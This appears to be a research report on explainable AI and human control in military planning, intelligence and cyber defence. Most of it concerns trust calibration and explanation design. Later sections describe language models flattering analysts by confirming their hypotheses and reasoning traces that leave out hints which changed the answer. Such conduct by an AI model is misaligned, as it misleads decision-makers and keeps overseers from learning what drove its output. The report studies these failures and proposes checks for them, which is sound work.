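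These results do not rule out overload in a real operation, where a planner may also be answering the radio and waiting for a weather update. Professionals may need less explanation than students because they already know why slope matters, or they may use more of it because they can spot a wrong value. The landing-zone experiment included no professional planners, so it cannot show which is the case.

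### Showing detail only when someone asks

Sewnath and Crijnen advise designers to reveal detail on demand. A planner would start with a simple map and open the features, sliders and weights when necessary, which would keep the screen clear without taking anything away. The experiment did not test this approach, because participants worked with each interface in turn and no condition let them move from a simple display to a detailed one as they wished.

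*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared different amounts of explanation in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. They saw little detail about the advice on some missions and a lot on others, and in a third condition they decided for themselves how much to see. The detailed version showed how the system had calculated each vehicle's speed, fuel use and risk of discovery, so a careful reader could find its mistakes.

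Given the choice, students opened the detailed version on 41% of missions. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened it and 12 opened it every time. Students were no better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice when they could choose than when the display was fixed. In the first experiment, they rated their workload higher when they could choose, possibly because they also had to decide whether to look.

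In the first experiment, the students opened the details more often for missions that seemed difficult. They did not do so significantly more often for missions labelled high-risk (40%, compared with 37% for low-risk ones), even though mistakes on those missions cost them more of their bonus. But the advice can be wrong on missions that look easy. Advice that is 80% reliable is wrong on ten of 50 missions. If the errors are spread evenly, someone who opens the details on 41% of missions would have them open for about four of those ten errors and would have to catch the other six without them.

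Constant detail did not help these students much either. In the first experiment, they accepted 92% of right advice with full detail and 88% with little detail, but full detail made them more inclined to agree with the system and no better at telling right advice from wrong. Detail on demand was therefore unlikely to improve their decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that features of the first design, such as mixing detailed and simple displays in one session, had weakened the effect. They removed those features for the second experiment, but accuracy still did not improve. Across all of their work with this task, however, more detail does improve accuracy and reduce decision time.

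Another option is for the system to decide when to show more. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes software that learns when additional information is likely to help a user. On standard test data, showing information selectively worked better than showing all of it or none. In experiments with people, each participant made 20 decisions, with a limit on how often extra information could appear. The learned rule sometimes did better than letting users choose, depending on the task. In military use, such a rule could hide details in a case that its training data did not cover.

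For landing zones, a fixed rule that planners can read may be enough. The aid would always show the features with hard limits, because planners cannot check a slope that is not on the screen. The weights could be hidden behind a button, but the aid would show them automatically whenever a small change in a weight would alter the ranking. With the two invented fields, for example, raising the weight on slope from 50% to 56% is enough to make them tie.

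## Explanation as one condition of human control

The participants in the landing-zone experiment could choose any field on the map, and two of the four interfaces also let them change how the system ranked the fields. A staff officer with an equally clear display might be able to do neither, for example because the helicopters are already in the air when the recommendation arrives. The STO's human factors researchers address this wider problem in their work on meaningful human control, which treats explanation as one of several requirements.

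### A workshop, a symposium and a task group

The Human Factors and Medicine panel followed its exploratory team of 2018 and 2019 with a workshop on the control of AI-based systems, HFM-322, whose proceedings appeared in 2023. A symposium, HFM-377, addressed human control in information warfare, which includes influence campaigns on social media. NATO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* reports contributions from 180 participants in 28 countries, and its executive summary describes human control as essential for interpreting data and coordinating military effects, and no longer a matter only for philosophers. Participants discussed testing AI repeatedly in operational environments and having users, engineers and scientists work together from the start. They also worried that human factors might become "the first victim of speed (again)" because technology changes much faster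 than people adapt.

The executive summary does not mention explanation, but it calls for robust ways to measure human control, which suggests that the field lacks them. Without such measures, a supplier can say that an explanation screen gives officers control, and the claim is hard to disprove.

Information warfare also limits what source-checking can do. According to the symposium's summary, the effects of influence operations take precedence in this field over whether the information is true. A staff can trace a rumour to its first post and prove it false without learning whether soldiers' families believe it, which may be more urgent to know.

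Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, point out that older research on trust was based on machines that performed a well-defined task well while a human supervised. Knowing how far people trusted such a machine helped to explain how they relied on it. It is less clear that this holds for more capable and interactive AI. The landing-zone software still fits the older description, since its task and scoring rules stayed the same. But a planner who spends an hour discussing a campaign with a language model has given it a dozen different tasks, and one trust rating at the end would average over all of them.

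The task group, HFM-330, worked for four years, according to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the same symposium. The STO released the group's report on 14 January 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group found broad agreement that human control is necessary but much less agreement about what it means in practice. The group treats control as part of a socio-technical system of people, organizations and machines, not as a simple attribute. If that is right, a buyer cannot certify human control by inspecting the software alone.

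The opening chapter of NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* sorts control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on. In the example of the brigade at the river, an officer who overrules the "northern bridge" assessment exercises control in real time, while a staff that decides a week earlier that the system must never count the same footage twice exercises prior control. One officer may hold all the control, or an analyst, a commander and a software supplier may share it. Control is direct when someone redirects a drone and indirect when someone sets the limits within which it chooses its own route.

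Explanations have different readers under each kind of control. In real-time control, an officer has to understand the current output within a few minutes. In prior control, test engineers have months to find out that the model gives too much weight to bridging vehicles, and they can use global explanations that would be useless to the officer. In distributed control, one person passes an explanation on to another, who uses it as evidence, as when the German analysts brief a commander.

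The group proposed 17 candidate methods for achieving control and used a "bowtie" model to link the levels at which people exercise it, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Explanation can therefore be only part of the answer. Safety engineers have long used their own bowtie diagrams, which put an unwanted event at the knot, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers marked on each side. In such a diagram, an explanation that lets an officer catch a bad plan is a barrier on the left. A stored record that lets investigators find the fault and correct it before the next operation is a barrier on the right. A programme that funds only explanation screens for officers provides no barriers on the right.

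The group's report also distinguishes generations of AI: planning and search algorithms, deep learning, and generative AI. Planning algorithms can often show their actual calculation, as the landing-zone software could, but the reasons generative AI gives for its output may have little to do with how it produced that output.

People also take part in a system for different reasons, which *Context Appropriate Human Involvement* lists as performance, resilience, safety, legality and the ethical commitments of the states concerned. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with another. For example, a planner who wants a faster route needs to know which leg takes longest, while a legal adviser wants to know whether the route crosses a neutral country.

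### One landing plan and six conditions

Van den Bosch and Roelofs, of the Dutch research organization TNO, consider what human control requires when military staff use AI to plan across land, sea, air, cyberspace and space. They take six conditions from Boardman and colleagues: freedom of choice, influence over the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict it. The conditions come from conceptual analysis.

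In an invented example, an AI proposes a landing at a small port that the opponent holds. A satellite photographs the harbour at 03:30. At 04:00 a cyber operation shuts down the coastal radar for a predicted 40 minutes. Aircraft spend the first 15 minutes attacking missile launchers near the port. The ships then make their 30-minute final approach and land troops to hold the harbour road. The plan appears on the commander's screen at 03:20, and the cyber unit needs a decision by 03:45.

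| Condition | What the commander needs | What an explanation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Another plan that is still possible, or the option not to land | Reasons why other plans ranked lower, but not the option itself |
| Influence over the system | A way to forbid the cyber operation and get a new plan | A hint about what to change, but not the means |
| Time | Enough minutes to check and discuss the plan | None, and reading it takes some |
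| Understanding of the situation | Whether there are civilian ships in the harbour | The assumption that the harbour is empty, but not whether this is true |
| Understanding of the system | How it decided that the radar would be off for long enough | Most of what is needed |
| Ability to predict the system | What it will order if the radar comes back early | Answers for the cases that someone thinks to ask about |

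The plan contains a mistake. The air attack and the approach together take 45 minutes, so the ships spend their last five minutes exposed to a working radar. If the system explains each part of the plan to the people responsible for it, the naval planners read that the radar will be off for 40 minutes and that their approach takes 30. The air planners read that their 15-minute attack fits easily into the shutdown. Both explanations are true, and both groups would approve. Separate explanations for each domain can therefore reassure the whole staff about a plan that fails because the combined tasks outlast the shutdown. A single timeline would show the five-minute overrun, and a global explanation would reveal its cause, which is that the system compares each task with the shutdown separately and never adds them up.

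The time needed for checking depends on how the headquarters organizes the work. If five groups each need six minutes to check their part, checking one after another takes 30 minutes, five more than they have. If they work at the same time, they finish in six minutes and have 19 left to discuss how the parts fit together. This change in procedure would help more than shorter explanations.

Helping planners predict what the system will do is harder. Each of the five parts can succeed or fail, which gives 32 combinations without counting delays. A counterfactual explanation can show what the system would do in one of them, such as a failed cyber operation followed by a successful air attack, but planners will not get through all 32 before 03:45. Those who have worked with the system for months may know roughly how it reacts to problems, but they learned this through practice rather than from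 anything on the screen.

Human control depends on all six conditions together, so a better explanation helps little if another condition is missing. For example, a commander who understands perfectly why a plan is bad still cannot stop it if the ships have passed the point where they could turn back.

### Planning as a joint effort

Van den Bosch and Roelofs recommend in their design guidelines that human and AI refine their understanding jointly. In the port example, a liaison officer might tell the system that last night's ferry is still at the quay. The system moves the landing to a second pier and shows that the new plan depends on a narrow channel. A naval officer knows that the channel has silted up. Each round gives the system a fact it lacked and shows the staff a dependence they had not noticed. A finished plan with a list of reasons would be less likely to do this.

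When staff correct a system over several rounds, its agreement with them can become less informative. Suppose the staff and the system each pick the better of two plans 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the system has instead come to reproduce the staff's view, its agreement adds no information, and their shared choice is right only 80% of the time, though the staff feel much surer of it. A sensible precaution would be to save the system's first answer, before anyone has corrected it, and show it next to the last one.

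Van den Bosch and Roelofs also want the design to counter automation bias. Joint refinement should help somewhat, because a staff that has to contribute cannot simply press "approve". But people can approve each small revision with as little scrutiny as they would have given the whole plan. A stronger measure would be to have planners write down their own choice before they see the machine's. This takes time, so it competes with another of the six conditions, and a headquarters could reasonably reserve it for irreversible decisions.

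The experiments described so far bear on these guidelines only indirectly. The Delft pilots' poor choices with the advisory display are some evidence for holding back a single recommendation. Those pilots did not correct the system or receive a revised answer, so their results cannot support joint refinement, which is only a plausible design idea for now. Giving people more say in the exchange also does not automatically make them better judges of the advice, as Tatasciore's students showed when they could choose how much detail to see.

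### Wood's case for familiarity over explanation

The list of six treats understanding a system and predicting it as separate conditions. Wood (2024), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, relies on this separation in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Wood argues that the people who deploy a military system need to predict what it will do and can often do so without knowing why, and that explanations mainly benefit the engineers who design the system and repair its faults.

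Wood's examples are mostly weapons, and many of these contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions. A gun system that defends a ship against missiles reacts mainly to an object's speed and heading. Crews learn in training when such weapons work and when they don't, which is enough for responsible use. Other weapons contain opaque AI, but in a setting where the opacity does little harm. In a competition under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several aspects of close air combat. Nobody can fully explain their manoeuvres, but the target in a dogfight is unlikely to be civilian.

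Wood then considers opaque systems that could do serious harm by mistake. If such a system operates without human supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the system might meet a target, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

Where a human does supervise, an explanation could in principle help, but Wood raises practical objections. A bad explanation can look like a good one. Wood borrows an example from Rudin in which one heat map shows why a classifier labeled a picture a Siberian husky, and a nearly identical map shows the evidence for labeling the same picture a transverse flute. A fuller explanation might expose the error, but a soldier in combat may not have time to read it or the training in computer science to follow it.

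Wood's most original objection is that institutions may conclude that anyone with general training can operate a system that explains itself, or that someone who has learned one such system can switch to another. They then spend less on the long joint training in which a person learns how a particular system behaves. Explainability becomes an ethical "check box", and armed forces deploy systems whose behavior nobody can reliably predict.

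Wood compares the right relationship to that of a handler and a military dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a good handler knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but predict this one less accurately than its handler does. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing. One of them means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and Wood must put the lead on immediately. Telling a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic does not help, because the stranger has no other sniffing to compare it with.

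The historical case is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with an advanced combat system, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood thinks that current methods could make the ship's system explainable, but that this would not have addressed the problem, which was poor teamwork among the crew, the machine and other units. The US Navy's investigation gives this view some support. The ship's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. But Wood also quotes a verdict that blames a poor interface, and explanation is partly a matter of interface design. A screen that displayed "climbing, like an airliner" might have corrected the crew even if it added no new data.

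The argument about unsupervised weapons does not apply to planning aids, because a decision support system by definition has a person who reads its output. The warning about the check box still applies, and is if anything more serious for software that NATO's principles require to be explainable. For example, the port plan's explanations for each domain are all true, and a supplier could use them to satisfy an inspector.

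The dog is a less convincing analogy for a planning aid. Buddy goes for a walk every day and shows within seconds what the sniffing meant, whereas a headquarters might run four large multi-domain exercises a year. Sixty exercises would take 15 years, and even if none produced a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be nearly 5% at 95% confidence. The supplier would have replaced the model many times in that period, and each update could make the staff's familiarity with it out of date without anyone noticing.

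The story about Buddy can also support the case for explanations. Sniffing is a visible sign of what the dog is about to do, and the handler has learned to read it. A planning aid that prints only a plan gives no such sign. If it also prints its main assumptions, an officer who has seen a few hundred sets of them may notice when a new set looks odd. Wood allows that explanations might supplement a well-trained team, but insists that the training comes first. That order seems right, because a number such as "bridging vehicles: +0.31" means little to anyone who has not seen what is normal, just as the sniffing means little to the stranger.

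### The reply from accountability

The best reply to Wood is that a commander has to account for a decision as well as make it. Carroll, in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, asks whether commanders can remain accountable when the logic that guides life-and-death decisions is hidden from them. Wood argues that it is reasonable to hold a dog handler responsible for the dog's mistakes, and that the same could apply to the handler of an AI. This settles who takes the blame, but not whether that person can explain what happened.

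Suppose the landing goes ahead and the ships sink the ferry. An inquiry asks why the commander believed the harbour was empty. The commander could answer that the system had done well in every exercise, which is a reason to trust the system in general but is not evidence about the ferry. If the commander can instead produce the 03:30 satellite image showing an empty quay, the inquiry has evidence about this harbour on that night, which others can test. They may find that the commander was careful and unlucky, or that the image was a day old.

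Wood could reply that commanders have always acted on advice they could not fully understand, from scouts, engineers and doctors. But a commander or an inquiry can question a scout, who bears some responsibility for a careless report. Nobody can question a dog, which is one reason armies limit the tasks they give dogs. The disagreement is about whether a good record is enough to justify a particular decision. It probably is when there are only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. But when a staff has 25 minutes to discuss a plan that could kill people on a ferry, it seems fair to demand reasons specific to that plan.

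The two sides are closer on what should happen afterwards. Wood values explanations for finding out why a system went wrong, which is also the purpose of an inquiry. This would be easier if the headquarters stored the inputs, the model version and exactly what the commander saw. Investigators could then rerun the system instead of relying on a later explanation that might not be faithful to what the model did. For this purpose, traceability matters more than a persuasive explanation.

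Outsiders may never see such a record. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds a system that is already opaque, so outsiders cannot verify how it works. *Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that Israel has provided little information about the workings of the target-generation and decision support systems it has used in Gaza. It also finds that the nature of the technology, the use of off-the-shelf products and the lack of clear guidance are making it harder to uphold commitments that commanders should understand their AI. Even if a commander receives excellent explanations, courts, parliaments and the public might receive none. Accountability to them depends on rules about disclosure and inspection, which explanation techniques cannot replace.

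A duty to explain can put the blame on the wrong person. If the log shows that the system displayed "harbour assumed empty" at 03:20, an inquiry may conclude that the commander knew of the assumption and accepted it. But the commander may never have opened that screen, or may have seen it only after the ships could no longer turn back. An inquiry that applied the six conditions would also ask how many minutes the commander had and whether anyone could still have changed the plan.

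## Visual analytics for intelligence analysts and cyber defenders

The commander in the port example may never have opened the screen that listed the system's assumptions. Visual analytics, which combines interactive graphics with automated analysis, can prevent this by having staff do their analysis on that screen. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, by Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues, proposes it as the main interface between people and AI in military data analysis. The seven authors come from institutions in Canada, Finland, Germany, Britain, Belgium and France, and from the NATO Communications and Information Agency.

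Lavigne and colleagues' paper appears in the proceedings of IST-210, a symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems held in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025, according to the NATO S&T Journal. The STO published the paper on 18 February 2026. Each of the symposium's 23 full papers went through at least two technical reviews, according to CTC (2025), an American company whose researcher won the best-paper award. Lavigne and colleagues call theirs a position paper. It proposes a framework and reports no user trial, so its claims about how such displays affect people still need testing.

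### Analyst and machine at the same display

Lavigne and colleagues are most interested in tasks that fall between manual work and full automation. The analyst works on these tasks with the AI in a continuous dialogue and keeps the authority to decide. The work consists of information foraging, which means finding and filtering relevant material, and sensemaking, which means fitting that material into an account of what is going on.

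The display should let the analyst trace a result to its sources, see how uncertain it is, and correct it. These features are meant to close two gaps that *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2022) identified. The output of explanation methods does not match how people reason about their subject, and its amount and level of detail do not match what people can take in. A LIME coefficient for "average packet size" illustrates the first gap, because a network defender is thinking about whether someone is stealing files.

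In the proposed framework, users guide the model's learning as well as its results, so their corrections can also change the model. This could help a detector adapt to a new network, but attackers could also exploit it. Lavigne and colleagues warn that manipulated inputs are more dangerous when a system keeps learning during use. An attacker could send harmless traffic that resembles a planned attack, wait for defenders to mark the alerts as false, and attack once the detector has learned to ignore the pattern. A safer design would store corrections for review before they reach the model. The detector would then adapt more slowly, an example of the conflict between robustness and security that the paper describes.

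### One cyber alert for two readers

AI tools that detect attacks on computer networks often produce alerts that give the suspicious indicator without any context. Lavigne and colleagues consider this harmful because people cannot see a network directly and depend on such tools to know what is happening in it.

Suppose one network connection in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector at a brigade headquarters flags 99% of malicious connections and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 connections, it would flag about 10 malicious and 100 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real. A tired defender who sees the alert "LOG-14: unusual outbound traffic, score 0.91" may mistake the score for a 91% chance of an attack.

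The display now adds context. LOG-14, a supply clerk's computer, has sent 300 megabytes to an outside address that no computer on the network had contacted before. Someone logged in to the clerk's account 11 minutes earlier, although the clerk is on leave. The computer's own activity log stops at 02:05, and the display marks the gap.

Even one of these facts can change the probability of an attack. If 80% of real attacks but only 5% of false alarms involve a new address, seeing one raises the probability from 9% to 61%. With the same score of 0.91, a scheduled backup, which occurs in 40% of false alarms and 2% of real attacks, would instead have lowered it from 9% to about 0.5%.

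Context of this kind could help people tell true alerts from false ones by making them more confident in some and less confident in others. If nine out of ten alerts are false, a good display should make defenders doubt most of them. Lavigne and colleagues tend to expect only an increase in confidence. They write that a better understanding of how detectors work leads to higher confidence, and they want displays of uncertainty to build trust, though they add that a system should deserve the trust it gets.

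The paper also notes that a forensic analyst and a system administrator need different information. It lists four questions that designers should answer before they build a display, and the answers for LOG-14 show how far apart the two readers are:

| Design question | System administrator | Forensic analyst |
|---|---|---|
| What information does the screen need to show? | Which services depend on LOG-14 and how to disconnect it | The original records in order, the gap after 02:05 and how the detector works |
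| What is the user looking for? | A harmless cause, such as a backup | The first trace of the intruder |
| What does the user want to achieve? | Stop the leak and keep supply orders moving | Reconstruct the break-in |
| What can the user conclude from the display? | Whether to isolate the computer now | Whether the intruder used the clerk's account elsewhere |

The administrator has minutes to respond, while the forensic analyst may have weeks to investigate. If the administrator's screen shows only "compromised", the natural reaction is to switch the computer off and reinstall its software, which can destroy evidence the analyst needs. The message "Disconnect from the network but leave running" would serve both of them. However, the analyst cannot date the break-in from a summary written for the administrator.

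Some attacks can't be recognized from a single alert. An intruder who stays in a network for months might cause one weak alert a week, each on a different computer, and defenders could reasonably dismiss every one. Lavigne and colleagues suggest designing views at several levels, which they call micro, meso, macro and meta. In this example, a wider view could show that all the dismissed alerts involved accounts from the same office.

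### An intelligence warning

Intelligence analysts deal with less tidy material, from raw sensor data to reports in which people describe what they think they saw. Suppose an AI warns that rail traffic to a garrison town near the border has tripled in a week. The display lets the analyst open the warning and see that it is based on satellite images of one station and 40 social media posts. The posts all come from three videos. After the analyst merges the duplicates, the estimated increase falls from threefold to twofold.

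The analyst then checks for gaps in the system's data. Cloud hid the neighbouring station all week, so some of the trains may have used a different route. Traffic also rose in the same week of each of the past four years, before an annual exercise. The commander needs a much shorter account, perhaps one chart of this year's traffic beside last year's with the missing station marked. Lavigne and colleagues count this kind of communication among the main uses of visual analytics.

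They also write that AI can find statistical regularities but cannot explain why they matter. That is a fair description of a program that counts trains but a poor one of current language models, which will readily suggest what the trains are for. The analyst then has to find out whether the suggestion is based on the evidence, which a display of rail traffic won't show.

### Explanation as a "necessary crutch"

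Unlike most STO work on explanation, the paper doubts whether most users should need explanations at all. Lavigne and colleagues argue that end users want tools they can rely on. Explanations may increase trust in an AI's statements, but for end users they are often "only a necessary crutch". Developers cannot guarantee that the system works correctly, because they often do not know where people will use it, and in secret work they may not be allowed to know.

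They make an exception for complex, high-stakes decisions, such as a medical diagnosis, where being able to question the AI can save lives. Even there, designers have to build explanation in from the start, because it cannot repair an unreliable model. For example, if a warning aid that chooses among ten possible targets is right 60 times in 100, and its explanations expose half of its errors, the staff still have only 60 right answers, along with 20 they know to be wrong and 20 they wrongly believe. Knowing that the aid has picked the wrong target does not tell them which of the other nine is right.

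The exception covers a lot of military work. The rocket warning, the port landing and the choice of where to put a brigade's only reserve are complex decisions with high stakes. The crutch argument applies better to routine tools whose users have no reason to inspect every result, such as a spam filter or a program that sorts incoming reports by topic.

### Monitoring the AI from a central office

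Lavigne and colleagues base their alternative on cybersecurity, where office workers rely on a security operations centre (SOC) to check their computers for intruders. The SOC collects data from the whole organization, looks for suspicious behaviour and coordinates the response. They propose that the SOC also monitor AI systems, using an extended version of the software that already gathers security records for its operators.

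The operators would need new measurements, including data drift and concept drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example when a drone unit switches to a different camera. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same inputs. If the opponent starts using bridging vehicles to carry fuel, for instance, a column of them no longer indicates a river crossing. The operators would also need a basic knowledge of how the models work.

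Their display would differ from a developer's, which focuses on training data and the model's internals. Lavigne and colleagues recommend ecological interface design, in which the screen shows the whole field of work, from the organization's goals and hazards down to individual data streams and model components. An operator who notices a fault in one camera feed could then trace it up to the warnings that depend on it. Possible responses include blocking a suspicious source, returning to an earlier version of the model, quarantining data and scheduling retraining.

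This has advantages over asking each user to judge each output. A SOC sees thousands of cases rather than the few that one officer sees. The SOC can spot an attack that affects several headquarters at once, and its staff can learn enough about the models to interpret what they see. *Rethinking Trust* (2025), a note by the company Messier 42, which presented its work at an STO meeting on generative AI, likewise recommends continuous monitoring and records of where data came from.

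Central monitoring works better the more often the system produces results that someone can check. If an aid's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the SOC needs to know the true answer in about 70 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Analysts can get that many in a day by investigating a network detector's alerts, but a brigade may make fewer than 70 river crossings in a whole war. For rare decisions, the SOC can still check whether the inputs look unusual, but this will miss decoys good enough to look like normal input.

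The SOC also lacks the local knowledge that makes explanations useful. It could correctly report that the model behind the rocket warning was working normally and still miss the duplicate sighting. If secrecy keeps developers from knowing how an intelligence unit uses their model, it may keep SOC operators from knowing too.

The person who receives the advice would still need access to its sources, a way to dispute it, and the SOC's findings. If the SOC discovers at 14:00 that a model has been faulty since 09:00, somebody has to find everyone who received an assessment in those five hours, including a commander who has already moved troops because of one. The paper describes how operators could coordinate repairs with developers, but not how they would withdraw advice already given. An obvious first step would be to attach a warning to each affected assessment on the recipient's display.

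### Chatbots that agree with the analyst

Language models could make displays like these easier to use, since they can summarize large amounts of text and create charts on request. Lavigne and colleagues see this benefit but warn that organizations often adopt the models hastily, without adequate protection against manipulated prompts or poisoned training data. They also worry that most current chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users whether or not the users are right. Intelligence is often incomplete and contradictory, so analysts have to weigh competing hypotheses, and this is harder with a chatbot that supports the first one they suggest.

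*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that matches their views to a correct one. Since developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, the training can reward chatbots for agreeing with users.

In the rail example, an analyst might write, "This looks like the annual exercise to me. Do you agree?" A sycophantic model would confirm it and cite the rise in earlier years. If the analyst had suggested preparations for an attack, the same model might have cited the size of the increase. Both answers would cite real evidence, so checking the sources would not reveal the sycophancy.

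Lavigne and colleagues suggest a visual explanation that shows which sources the system prioritized, which patterns it detected and how it reached its conclusion. Such a display could reveal that the model did not account for the missing station. It would show the influence of the analyst's own opinion only if it treated the analyst's question as an input. It is simpler for the analyst to word the question without that opinion. The analyst could also ask for the best case for each hypothesis separately, but a good language model will write a fluent case for both, so the analyst still has to compare the evidence.

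Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, describe an exchange that shows how hard it is to recognize sycophancy. For a paper at an STO symposium in May 2025, they asked Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, how armed forces could use language models. Copilot first answered confidently that the models could produce realistic reactions for wargames. After further questions, it answered that they produce nonsense and struggle with complex scenarios. It is unclear from the conversation alone whether the questions drew out a more accurate answer or Copilot was agreeing with the questioners' evident doubts.

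### Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

A language model can also explain its own output in clear prose when an officer asks, but using this explanation in place of the other techniques is risky. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *AI for Military Decision Making* that language models can mislead users by "fabricating justifications" and can make them more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The experiment with persuasive explanations supports the second part of that warning, since people relied more on wrong predictions as well as right ones.

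*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily an honest one. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better or worse.

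An analyst's opinion in a question is much like a hint. If that opinion decides the model's answer in 20 cases out of 100, and the model's stated reasons show this in five of them, the analyst can set aside those five answers. The opinion still decided 15 of the remaining 95, so reading the stated reasons has reduced the risk only from 20% to about 16%.

Staff can test for this by asking the same question twice, with the opposite opinion stated the second time. If the conclusion changes and both explanations mention only the trains, the explanations have left out the opinion's influence. Staff can test the influence of a source by removing it and asking again.

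A single repeat is not enough, however, because a language model's answers can vary for no apparent reason. When Johansson and Riihonen asked Copilot again on another day which military materials it could summarize, its answer included several new kinds. If a model's answer is "attack" in 70% of identical runs, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. Running the model 20 times with a source and 20 times without it would be more informative. A drop from 14 "attack" answers to 6 would probably not be due to chance. If there is time, software could do this automatically for an important warning.

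The STO has held meetings about generative AI, but the presentations from 2025 offer little on this problem. At that year's specialists' meeting, IST-HFM-225, in Wachtberg, Germany, Messier 42's contribution was about security. *Human Factors and Human Systems Integration of Military Applications of Generative AI* (Flemisch, 2025), a set of slides that appears to come from the same meeting, states that "Transparency and Meaningful Human Control are key!" but offers no method for checking whether a model's account of itself is true. A second meeting followed in Wachtberg in March 2026, according to a notice from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists' Meeting on "Military Applications of Generative AI"*.

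An STO task group is also developing a standard framework for assessing language models for military use, according to RMA's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*. Paired questions would fit well in this framework. They require no access to a model's internals, so a defence ministry could test a commercial product with them and repeat the test after every update.

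## What the studies measured and what other experiments show about trust

Asking a language model paired questions can show whether its stated reasons are reliable, but not whether an officer who reads them makes better decisions. To find that out, researchers have to observe people using an aid that is sometimes wrong. None of the six STO cases includes such a test.

| Case | Participants | Profession | Was the AI real? | Did it give people wrong advice? | Outcome |
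|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German interviews | 5 | Army intelligence officers | No, an imagined system | No, it gave no advice | Opinion |
| Chess explanation | None | None | Yes, a neural network | No users | None measured on people |
| NATO power index | None | None | Yes, four models | No users | Accuracy of the models |
| Landing zones | 8 | None were mission planners | Partly, a rule-based score | None reported | Performance and opinion |
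| Planning across domains | None | None | No | No users | None, a conceptual analysis |
| Visual analytics | None | None | No, a proposed framework | No users | None, a position paper |

The six cases involved 13 people. Five did the job being studied but had no software to use, and the other eight used software for a job that was not their own. Neither group's results can show appropriate reliance.

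The German researchers, the NATO headquarters team, and Lavigne and colleagues all concluded that people in different jobs need different explanations. They are probably right, but they based this on interviews or argument. The teams differ more on what to do about opaque models. The NATO and Dutch teams gave people models simple enough to read, while the chess demonstration was an attempt to explain a model too complex to read. Lavigne and colleagues would have specialists monitor the AI so that most users need no explanation, whereas van den Bosch and Roelofs want users to understand the system and influence it. Counting the errors that staff catch under each approach would settle part of this disagreement.

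The open STO publications examined so far include no trial that varied how often an aid was right. The reports that require a login may include one.

### How to measure calibration

The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, as in the 100-case example of the river aid, is easy to understand, but it can mislead when people accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Psychologists therefore often use a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes:

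*d*′ = z(*a*) − z(*b*).

As in that example, *a* and *b* are the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A *d*′ of zero means people cannot tell right advice from wrong.

Suppose a trusting officer accepts 98% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice, while a sceptical officer accepts 60% and 47%. The gap is 13 percentage points for both, but *d*′ is about 1.0 for the trusting officer and 0.3 for the sceptical one. The trusting officer can tell good advice from bad fairly well but accepts most of the bad advice, so a warning about the consequences of errors might be enough. The sceptical officer is much less able to tell them apart and needs better information.

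Acceptance rates do not show whether the advice made any difference. An officer who had already chosen the northern bridge will accept "northern bridge" without having relied on the machine. Researchers can deal with this by recording an answer before and after the advice. When there are two options, advice can change the result in these two situations:

| First answer | Advice | If the person switches | If the person does not switch |
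|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Corrects a mistake | Keeps a mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Makes a new mistake | Avoids a mistake |

This method also has a drawback. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so a trial can underestimate how much staff would rely on an aid whose answer they see first.

Researchers can also compare trust ratings with the aid's known reliability. A trust questionnaire alone cannot show whether users' trust is well calibrated, because the right rating depends on how reliable the aid is. A rating of four out of five may be sensible for an aid that is right 90% of the time, but it is far too high for one that is right half the time.

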